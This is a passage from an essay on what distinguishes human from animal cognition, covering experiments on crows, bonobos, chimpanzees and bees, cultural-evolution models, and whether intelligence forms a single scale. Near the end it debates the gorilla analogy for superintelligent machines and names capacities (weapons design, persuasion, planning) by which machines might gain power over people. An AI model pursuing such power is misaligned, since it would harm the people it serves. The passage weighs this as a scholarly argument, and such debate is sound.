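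A stricter test would train animals at one depth of nesting and test them at a greater one. Liao and colleagues chose not to try it because even children struggle. Adults struggle too, as an experiment in *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* shows. People practised sequences with up to three levels of nesting, and only about 40 per cent of them correctly handled the first sequence with four. If most people fail, we could learn very little from a crow's failure, though success would be impressive.

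Chomsky doesn't think either bracket study shows that animals understand recursion, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Suggest a New Layer to Crows' Cognitive Complexity*. He can point out that Merge has no limit, while an experiment samples only a few short sequences. But people rarely nest clauses more than two deep, so Merge is hard to demonstrate in humans too. *The language faculty that wasn't* proposes that people learn nested constructions one at a time, using general skills for learning sequences. That would explain why people fail at deep nesting, and it would make recursion look much more like a difference of degree.

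Wild bonobos may have a simpler ingredient of language, the ability to combine meaningful units. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that bonobos combine calls so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts. In some combinations one call seems to modify the other, roughly as "former" does in "former president". The researchers inferred the meanings from what was happening when the bonobos called. If they are right, humans are not the only apes that combine meanings. But the combinations they reported were pairs of calls, and Merge requires an animal to treat a pair as a unit and combine it with something else.

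### Memory for the order of events

Johan Lind, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist think the decisive difference comes earlier, in how animals remember what they have just perceived. They hypothesize that only humans store the order of events faithfully. Other animals keep a separate trace of each stimulus, which fades within seconds or minutes. After a green light and then a red one, the red trace is stronger because it is fresher, but the animal has no record that green came first. It would have trouble telling "flesh flies gather" from "flesh gather flies", an example from Lind and Jon-And.

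They also suggest why evolution might not have supplied a better memory. An animal that can distinguish 100 stimuli has 100 situations to learn about. If it attends to ordered pairs, it has 10,000, and if it attends to ordered triples, it has a million. Most of these will never occur, but an animal with a short life still doesn't have time to learn about many of them.

Animals can still carry out long sequences of actions, because each action changes what the animal sees and so can prompt the next. A chimpanzee with a nut on an anvil can pick up a stone without remembering how the nut got there. But such sequences are slow to learn. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to put together the five basic actions of nut cracking.

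Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist tested the hypothesis against more than 100 published experiments on many species and found that fading traces accounted for the results well. In a study of zebra finches, the birds learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. If they had learned the rule that the first and last sounds must match, they should have responded to ABBA and BAAB, which follow the rule, but not to ABAB and BABA. They did roughly the opposite. The trace theory predicts this, because ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which had brought them a reward.

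A rule against repeated sounds would also explain these choices, so the experimenters trained the birds on new sequences in which repeats did not indicate the correct response. Performance dropped sharply, and only two birds learned the task, apparently by rote. The trace theory had also predicted this, since some of the new sequences leave almost identical traces.

In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), Lind and colleagues report that bonobos failed to learn to distinguish the order of two stimuli even after more than 2,000 trials, whereas people learned to do it almost immediately. Few other comparisons between humans and apes show such a large gap.

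But the bonobos did worse than the theory requires. If traces differ in strength, a strong red trace and a weak green one should feel different from a weak red trace and a strong green one, and Lind and Jon-And agree that traces allow rough discriminations like this. So something about the test may have contributed to the failure, such as the bonobos' motivation or how the experimenters presented the stimuli. The same point makes it less clear that the difference is one of kind. If trace strengths carry some information about order, sharper and longer-lasting traces would carry more of it, and part of the human advantage could come from a better version of the same memory.

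### Imagining and weighing evidence

Children at a pretend tea party keep track of imaginary tea while knowing the cups are empty. Psychologists call this secondary representation, and many think we also need it to plan and to understand other people's beliefs. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports a test for this ability in Kanzi, who had learned to communicate through a keyboard of symbols and could respond to spoken questions.

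An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent cups, then pretended to pour one of them back. Asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have been full in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). With imaginary grapes in two jars, he was right in 31 of 45. Guessing would produce a score as lopsided as either of these less than 2 per cent of the time, and Kanzi wasn't rewarded for correct answers, so rewards couldn't have taught him the game. Offered a choice of real or pretend juice, he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he doesn't seem to have confused the two.

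The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests another explanation for these scores in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi may have thought one of the cups could contain something he couldn't see, and pointed to the one nobody had tipped out. Daniel Povinelli, a co-author of *Darwin's mistake*, raises a similar worry in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*. The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule this explanation out, because an ape with a vague hope about one cup would still prefer the cup with visible juice in it. The grape test doesn't rule it out either, because the experimenter again emptied one container and left the other alone. One way to separate the explanations would be to pretend to empty both cups and then pretend to refill one, so that Kanzi couldn't succeed by choosing the cup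 nobody had emptied.

Others doubt that following a pretence is the same as pretending. The comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello says in PBS's *Can apes play pretend?* that, to be convinced, he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour water himself. The psychologist Paul Harris points out in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-old children routinely do such things. Reports of female chimpanzees carrying sticks as if the sticks were infants are only anecdotal.

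Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can give him a better version of the test. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test other apes, including some without his training. That training quite possibly gave him the ability. This would make him a poor guide to wild bonobos, but it would still count against a difference in kind, because an ape brain would have acquired secondary representation.

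There is stronger evidence that apes can weigh evidence. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*. In the first two, a chimpanzee got a clue about which of two boxes held food, chose a box, got a clue in favour of the other box and could choose again. The strong clue was seeing food through a window, and the weak clue was hearing it rattle. The chimpanzees switched far more often when the second clue was the stronger one.

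An animal could do this by reacting to whichever clue made the stronger impression, without comparing the two. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes the later experiments, which make this explanation less likely. When the experimenters removed the box with the strongest clue, the chimpanzees chose the box with a weak clue over one with none, so they had not ignored the weaker clue. They were also more likely to change their minds after two different weak clues, a rattle and the sound of a second piece of food dropping in, than after the same rattle twice.

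In the last experiment, the new information undermined the old. A chimpanzee chose a box after hearing it rattle, then saw the experimenter take out a stone that could have made the noise. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk about this research, describes a control in which the experimenter took out a leaf instead. Neither a stone nor a leaf is food, but only the stone explains the rattle. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after seeing the stone, and the result was similar when the first evidence was visual and a picture of an apple undermined it. This is hard to explain unless the chimpanzees remembered why they had chosen the first box.

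Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, offered chimpanzees a smaller but certain reward after they chose a cup. Those that had not seen where the food went were more likely to accept it. Josep Call worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent.

None of this directly contradicts Penn and colleagues, who say that only humans reason about causes nobody can observe, such as forces and mental states, because the chimpanzees could see the stone. But anyone who thought that only humans reconsider their reasons for a belief now has to explain the leaf control. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Hanna Schleihauf suggests that humans are special because "We give and ask for reasons".

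The evidence on that point is mixed. According to the conference abstract, chimpanzees changed their minds more often when a competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes responded more to conflicting physical evidence than to disagreement from a peer, while young children did the reverse. Chimpanzees may well be able to use what others know but care less about it than children do.

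### Whether one missing capacity could explain the rest

In each of the surviving theories, one capacity gives rise to many others. Penn and colleagues derive much of language and culture from relational reasoning. Lind and Jon-And think that poor memory for sequences could have kept animals from evolving language, and that it also limits imitation and causal learning. These theories are partly compatible, since recursive language may need faithful memory for order. A learner that can't remember what order sounds came in will never notice that the sequence is nested.

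But neither theory explains the other's main result. In the matching test, all the shapes are on the screen together, so poor memory for sequences can't explain why the baboons failed with two icons. Distinguishing green-then-red from red-then-green doesn't require an analogy, so a lack of relational reasoning can't easily explain the bonobos' difficulty over 2,000 trials. Either humans differ from other apes in at least two ways, or both failures have a more general cause, such as the smaller memory capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose.

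Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, argued in a 2012 review that human minds are a mosaic of shared and unique processes. Daniel Haun, in a review for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, raises the further possibility that every human capacity exists in some other species and only the combination is unique. Because capacities interact, the combination could let humans do things that no single capacity would.

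Haun also warns that researchers underestimate how much members of one species differ. Researchers used to assume that all humans share a concept of exact number, until studies of people whose language has no exact number words showed that the concept depends on culture. An experiment that compares chimpanzees with psychology students may therefore measure the effects of schooling as well as differences between species. The animal samples are also often tiny. Two crows or one bonobo can show that an ability is possible for their species, but if they fail, other members of the species might still succeed. A claim of human uniqueness is therefore almost impossible to establish. In principle a single success could refute it, but every success so far has left some room for a simpler explanation.

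*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf's reply to Penn and colleagues, calls it premature to trace all the differences between human and animal minds to one trait. Suddendorf thinks there is an apparent break between them because our closest relatives have all died out. If Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* were still alive, psychologists could give them the bracket task and the analogies and see whether scores rose gradually or all at once. With only chimpanzees and humans left to compare, both views predict a large gap.

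## The case that culture, not individual intelligence, made the difference

Most experiments on animal minds compare one animal with one person, but outside the laboratory people hardly ever rely on what they worked out alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argue that a single human isn't much more intelligent than a single ape, and that humans pulled ahead because they learn so faithfully from one another. Each generation can start from the best techniques of the last and improve them. Over time this produces cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that no individual could have invented alone. The biologist Kevin Laland also gives social learning a central place, though he thinks humans have other advantages too.

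Children are surprisingly poor at inventing tools. If they have to make one by themselves, for example by bending a wire into a hook, as a crow has done, they do no better than other species that use tools flexibly until they are eight or nine, according to Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else. People even copy actions that serve no purpose, such as tapping a box before raking a reward out of it, while chimpanzees leave out the tapping. Copying everything is a good policy for a learner who can't see why a technique works, which is usually the case with human technology.

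### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known test of this view, which the researchers call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They propose that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating and understanding what others want, and that these skills appear early in childhood. On their account, most other human abilities come later, as children absorb what their society knows, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of them.

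The hypothesis predicts that at some age before schooling, children should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects but already well ahead at dealing with people. If humans were simply more intelligent all round, the children should be ahead by about the same amount at both.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on them. In the physical tasks, participants tracked a hidden reward as it moved, chose the larger of two quantities and worked out from a rattle which cup held something. In the social tasks, they watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves, used another person's cues to find a reward, followed someone's gaze and inferred what a person was trying to do. The table gives the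 percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones, as the hypothesis predicts. However, much of the social gap comes from social learning, which counts for a third of the social score despite having only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

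The tie on causality is also somewhat accidental. Children did clearly better on the three tasks that required a judgement before acting (85 per cent against 61 in the rattle task, for instance), but chimpanzees made up the difference on a single trial, in which 74 per cent of them used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 per cent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might be special in grasping hidden causes in general, with other people's mental states as one example. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view, which would make the social advantage one effect of a broader ability.

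The tests were also better at revealing a social gap than a physical one. A participant who knew nothing had a chance of guessing correctly on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and lucky guesses push everyone's scores closer together.

Comparing captive apes with home-reared children may not be fair. The children had grown up in families that talked to them and showed them things, and they had been using language for about a year. Their experimenters were human, and a parent sat in the room. An ape that fails to copy a human stranger might copy another ape well.

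Herrmann and colleagues reply that their apes lived in the richest surroundings available to captive apes and had grown up in close contact with human carers. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, they found no evidence that it mattered whether the animals interacted with a human or with a member of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. One could add that a deprived upbringing should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks.

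These replies address nervousness better than upbringing, because an ape that is comfortable around people still hasn't had two years of adults pointing things out to it. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred dogs to live with them. Dogs haven't built up a culture, so some of the social tasks may measure how well a species gets on with humans rather than how well it could sustain a culture.

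### How better copying turns decline into growth

Even if humans learn from others somewhat more faithfully than apes do, it isn't obvious why that should lead to spacecraft. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) offers a simple model in which it could.

Imagine that *N* people are learning a skill, such as making nets, and that all of them try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Copying is imperfect, and the most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α. Results also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few lucky or inventive learners end up better than the expert. The next generation copies the best of these. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

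−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. The first term is the loss in copying. The product β ln *N* is how far above the average the best of *N* people can be expected to be, and it grows with the group because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. The 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for learners' results. It has a long upper tail, which pulls the average result a little above the most common one.

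Skill accumulates if the sum is positive and declines if it is negative. The sum is zero when *N* equals *e* raised to the power of α/β − 0.577. That is about 227 learners for a skill with α six times as large as β, and about 1,670 for a harder skill with α eight times as large.

In a group of 1,000, then, the easier skill improves and the harder one decays. But if people became slightly better at copying, so that the copying loss α for the harder skill fell by 7.5 per cent, from 8 times β to 7.4 times, that skill would improve too. Enlarging the group from 1,000 learners to 1,700 would have the same effect.

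Varied mistakes are useful in this model. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero, and nothing would get better. To improve, a group needs learners who lose little on average but sometimes stumble on a better method.

This is a threshold effect, though a gentler one than in fission. Above the threshold, skill rises by a fixed amount per generation instead of multiplying, and it rises very little if the group is only just large enough. Growth could speed up if better skills fed more people and so produced more learners, but the equation doesn't include that feedback. Growth should also stop eventually, because more advanced techniques are usually harder to copy. α/β should therefore rise as a skill improves, until a group of a given size can only maintain its current level of skill.

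Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had a toolkit of about 24 items. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these tools became rarer and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

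Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for any given skill, excluding children, the oldest people and, because men and women did different work, one sex. He argues that isolation left too few learners to sustain the hardest skills, but enough to sustain stone tools, which are easier to copy and even improved. The harsh climate is a poor alternative explanation, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, made barbed spears and had a 14-step process for making bone-tipped arrows. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

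Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still made baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy canoes, which are all harder to make. If Henrich were right, they should have stopped making canoes before bone points. This seems to me their most damaging objection, because it concerns the case the model was meant to explain.

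Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person. In many small-scale societies, people learn most skills from their parents, and simulations show no link between group size and skill if people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection in an extended version of his model, where people sometimes copy their parents and otherwise copy the best person. This slows the change in skill but leaves the threshold where it was. So it matters a lot whether people ever learn from anyone other than their parents, and some of the fieldwork that Vaesen and colleagues cite, from Fiji and Siberia, suggests that they do.

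Group size has been a poor explanation of differences between societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested it alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Laboratory experiments in which people pass on designs for things like paper aeroplanes and baskets give group size more support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected.

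The eight studies compare human societies, whose members presumably copy about equally well, so they test the effect of *N*. The step from apes to humans could have depended much more on α. The criticism therefore weakens the Tasmanian story more than the general idea. If the general idea is right, it would also change what human evolution suggests about AI takeoff, but for now it is only a possibility. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure α and β for real skills. Without similar figures for apes, nobody can say which side of the threshold they are on.

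### Animals that learn what they did not invent

If culture made the difference, human culture must have something that animal cultures lack. One candidate is the ability to learn things from others that one would not have discovered alone. Some researchers think apes can't do this. In their view, an ape that watches another crack nuts only becomes interested in the nuts and stones, and then reinvents the technique for itself. If they are right, ape traditions can never go beyond what a single ape could discover.

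In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring while putting the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back. In three months, none managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to use the box, each after at least nine chances to see it done.

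This is good evidence that the chimpanzees learned from other chimpanzees, so the 10 per cent that Herrmann's chimpanzees scored for learning from a human may understate what the species can do. But the learning was slow and unreliable. One chimpanzee was close by for 406 successful demonstrations and never solved the box. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the successful chimpanzees learned the sequence of actions or only that the balls and the drawer were worth attention. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn a harder skill, making and using stone flakes, in any of six social learning conditions.

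Bumblebees have passed a similar test. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator, five learned to open the box.

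All five had watched a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed. So the successful bees may have learned a single movement rather than a two-step plan. Even so, they learned from another bee something that none had discovered alone. If bumblebees can do that, the ability can't explain why humans are so far ahead, for the same reason that vocal imitation can't.

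In both experiments, though, people introduced the technique. The bees' trainers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab before any bee would touch it. The results suggest that animals can pass on an advanced technique once one of them has learned it, but not that a group would develop one through small improvements.

Some animal groups do make improvements. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one of the birds with a newcomer. They also describe a young female Japanese macaque whose habit of washing sweet potatoes in a stream had a lasting influence on other macaques. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route, and a single macaque could surely have tried seawater.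 *The transition from animal to human culture* takes the more traditional position that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally do not improve or become more complex.

### Culture without an obvious stopping point

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think human culture is distinguished by its open-ended scope, while other systems accumulate changes only until they reach a limit. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents influence offspring without changing their genes. These are epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical changes that affect how genes work, and parental effects, such as those of a mother's condition on her young. They conclude that faithful transmission and cumulative change, which researchers have focused on, occur outside human culture too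 and so probably don't explain its power.

Humpback whale songs look a lot like cumulative culture, because they change, spread between groups and become more complex. Leafcutter ants, which ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) also mentions, are a weaker example. A new queen starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. That is accumulation, but much of it has happened in the fungus's genes, so it is weak evidence of what ants can learn.

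Morgan attributes the limit on animal cultures to how animals think about their actions. They may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals within goals. Humans can do both. To make breakfast for his sons, Morgan has to get out the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these is a small goal with its own ordered steps. Because people can keep adding and nesting steps, there is always another technique they could develop.

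In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) draws a distinction that closely matches the economist's distinction between doing the same thing better and doing something new. Derex separates refining techniques that use known natural effects from discovering new effects to use. Improving the bow, even for centuries, will not produce a gun, which depends on the chemistry of gunpowder. The pigeons' routes are also a clear case of refinement. Derex attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the discovery of new effects.

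Open-endedness is difficult to establish, since no finite record can show that a process will never stop. Early humans made Acheulean hand-axes with little change for more than a million years, and an observer at the time would have had good reason to think their culture had reached its limit. Chimpanzees have used tools for at least thousands of years, perhaps millions, and their slow progress doesn't show whether their culture has a limit either. The difference between the two species today is enormous, but it could come from how fast their cultures grow rather than from a limit on chimpanzee culture.

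If Morgan is right that animal cultures stall because animals can't handle nested goals, then a difference between individual humans and individual apes allowed human culture to take off. That difference sounds much like the recursion and memory for sequences that other theorists propose, and it raises the same question of whether animals lack the capacity or just have less of it. So culture may explain how humans got so far ahead, but the explanation still requires some difference in individual intelligence.

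### Abilities that strengthen one another

Laland and Seed conclude that no single uniquely human trait explains human performance. Humans are unusually good in many areas, and each ability makes the others more useful.

Planning for the future shows how this could work. Western scrub-jays store extra food in a room where they have learned to expect no breakfast, and apes will pass up a small reward now for a tool that will get them a better one later. Apes do less well when the future is uncertain. If a reward could drop out of either of two exits, children of three or four learn to hold a hand under each, but apes do not. Laland and Seed think people plan better because they can reflect on their own predictions and notice that these might be wrong. Language then lets people compare their predictions with each other, and computer models suggest that sharing knowledge makes searching through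 many possibilities much more efficient.

The same applies to tools. Children learn much of their skill with them by watching other people, and they learn more from a demonstration if they understand that someone is trying to teach them. Better tools give the next generation more to learn, so small advantages could compound quickly. Suppose that five abilities each made a person 1.5 times as effective. Together they would make the person 3.5 times as effective if their effects added, but about 7.6 times as effective if they multiplied.

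The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly these abilities reinforce one another. Without such measurements, the account fits almost any experimental result, which makes it harder to refute than the theories it replaces but also less informative. One test would be to teach an ape a human ability and see whether its other abilities improve. Sarah, the chimpanzee who matched padlocks with can openers, and Kanzi, the bonobo who kept track of imaginary juice, had both learned to communicate with symbols. Laland and Seed would expect these results, but both apes also spent years in unusually close contact with people, so learning symbols may not be the cause.

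## The objection that intelligence is not a single scale

If human performance comes from many abilities that strengthen one another, it may be a mistake to speak of a human "level". A level is a position on a scale, and several writers deny that any single scale puts apes, people and machines in a definite order. If they are right, "above human level" has no general meaning, which undermines forecasts that rely on the phrase.

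### A bird with a better memory

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, survives the winter on seeds it has hidden. Each bird buries 22,000 to 33,000 seeds a year in up to 2,500 places and recovers about two-thirds of them up to 13 months later, according to Susan Milius in Science News. But the biologist Diana Tomback estimated about 7,700 hiding places a year for birds in the Sierra Nevada.

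Nutcrackers find their hidden food more often than they would by digging at random. About two in three of their attempts succeed early in the year, before rodents start raiding the stores, according to Stanford University's *Finding Hidden Caches*. In *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species*, Bednekoff, Balda and colleagues (1997) tested nutcrackers and three related species up to 250 days after the birds had hidden food, and all four still did better than chance.

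Balda also had one of his graduate students hide seeds. After 30 days, the student found about half as many caches as a bird typically did, Milius reports. One student is a tiny sample, and the student, unlike a wild bird, didn't need the seeds to survive. The student would surely have beaten the bird with a notebook, so even this comparison depends on which tools people may use. The birds' advantage may also be narrow. *Social context hinders humans but not ravens* cites evidence that another member of the crow family has a short-term memory only about as good as ours.

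### The case against a single scale

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that this kind of unevenness is common. Natural selection favours the skills that a species' way of life demands, and a species can be good at one without being good at another. Dogs are exceptionally good at communicating with people, but wolves are better at using physical clues to find hidden food. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools, yet ravens do better at most string-pulling puzzles. Chimpanzees can work out what a rival sees, but orangutans, which live mostly alone, are better at resisting a tempting action.

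Bräuer and colleagues also object to how psychologists choose their tests. Many psychologists begin with something humans do well, such as following a pointing finger, and measure how close other species come. An ape's failure at this shows little, because wild apes compete for food and rarely tell each other where it is. Chimpanzees that had to beg from people seemed to have little idea of what others could see. But chimpanzees that had to compete with each other for food took account of what their rival could see.

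A psychologist who ranked species by what pigeons do well might get a different order. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the player may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. Pigeons learned to switch almost every time, while people tended to switch about as often as switching won. Switching on two-thirds of trials wins only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always switching.

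In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) extends the argument to machines. He names eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has evidence for a correct order of intelligence among them. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly accepts that AI systems will exceed people in many respects, but he doesn't expect any single system to do everything better than them.

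The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. He says that calling an action intelligent is an evaluation, like calling it moral, so there is no hidden property for a scale to measure. That conclusion seems hasty, because "good at chess" is also an evaluation, and chess ratings still predict who will win.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and that we lack adequate ways to measure it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. As a caution, she describes a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but was actually watching its questioner for unintended signs that it should stop. A machine's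 correct answers could also come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure.

### The gorilla comparison

The vagueness of the word "intelligence" matters most when forecasters use comparisons with animals to argue that superintelligent machines would be dangerous. Nick Bostrom said in a 2015 radio interview that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than people could therefore be very powerful relative to us. His example was the gorilla, whose fate now depends on what humans do.

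The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, replies that people who make this comparison assume what they should prove. The comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which capacities would put people in the gorilla's position. Its proponents would have to explain what the machine can do and how that becomes power over people who may resist.

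The objection is fair against the bare comparison with gorillas, and the evidence on culture strengthens it. An unarmed person alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. Humans dominate gorillas through weapons, organisation and knowledge built up over many generations, so a higher score on a test of individual reasoning wouldn't be enough to give machines similar dominance over people. A forecaster could repair the argument by claiming that machines will be better than people at, for example, designing weapons, persuasion or long-range planning, and defending each claim separately. That version doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, though it is harder to make.

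Brock adds that good performance doesn't show that a system has interests of its own. This point matters less for judging how dangerous a system is, because it can steer effectively towards a harmful outcome without caring about it. Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can be destructive.

### Order without amounts

Brock makes a different objection in a later essay, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be added as well as ordered. Length qualifies, because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Nobody has shown that intelligence can be added in this way. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

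Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch others. Equal steps on the Mohs scale are not equal differences in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Still, diamond is harder than topaz. Even if Brock is right, it could make sense to rank one mind above another, though not to say how far above. Kelly's objection challenges the ranking itself, because it relies on cases where each of two minds is better than the other at something.

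### Whether abilities go together

One reply to Kelly is that abilities are more strongly correlated than his examples suggest. Brock recounts that in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review the evidence for the same pattern in animals.

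A general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of the tendency. Researchers give several tests to many individuals and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. They then find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between individuals. If it gives every test a positive weight, they call it a general factor. For *k* tests that all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share of variation it captures is

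(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If six tests are unrelated, the general factor still accounts for 17 per cent of the variation in scores, because a weighted sum of the scores can always capture at least one test's worth. If every correlation between the tests is 0.28, the share is 40 per cent, which is typical of human studies. A general factor can therefore look strong even when a good score on one test is only a rough guide to the score on the next.

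The best animal evidence comes from mice, in which *g* usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. Mice with a higher *g* were also better at finding efficient ways to search a maze and at working out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by elimination. In a study of 43 mice, *g* was not explained by fear, general activity or physical ability.

The evidence from apes is mixed. In one study of 99 chimpanzees, researchers found a general factor and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it. The results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. But when Herrmann and colleagues analysed the scores of the chimpanzees and toddlers they had tested in 2007, they found no general factor in either species. The toddlers' result suggests that this set of tests was a poor way to look for a general factor, since human *g* is one of the most frequently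 replicated findings in psychology.

Small samples are a bigger problem. In a study of 16 New Zealand robins, one factor accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in performance on six tasks. With so few birds, chance would produce a figure of about a third even if the tasks were unrelated, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that they are related. Correlations between tasks are often weak too. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, cites three earlier studies in which between 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25.

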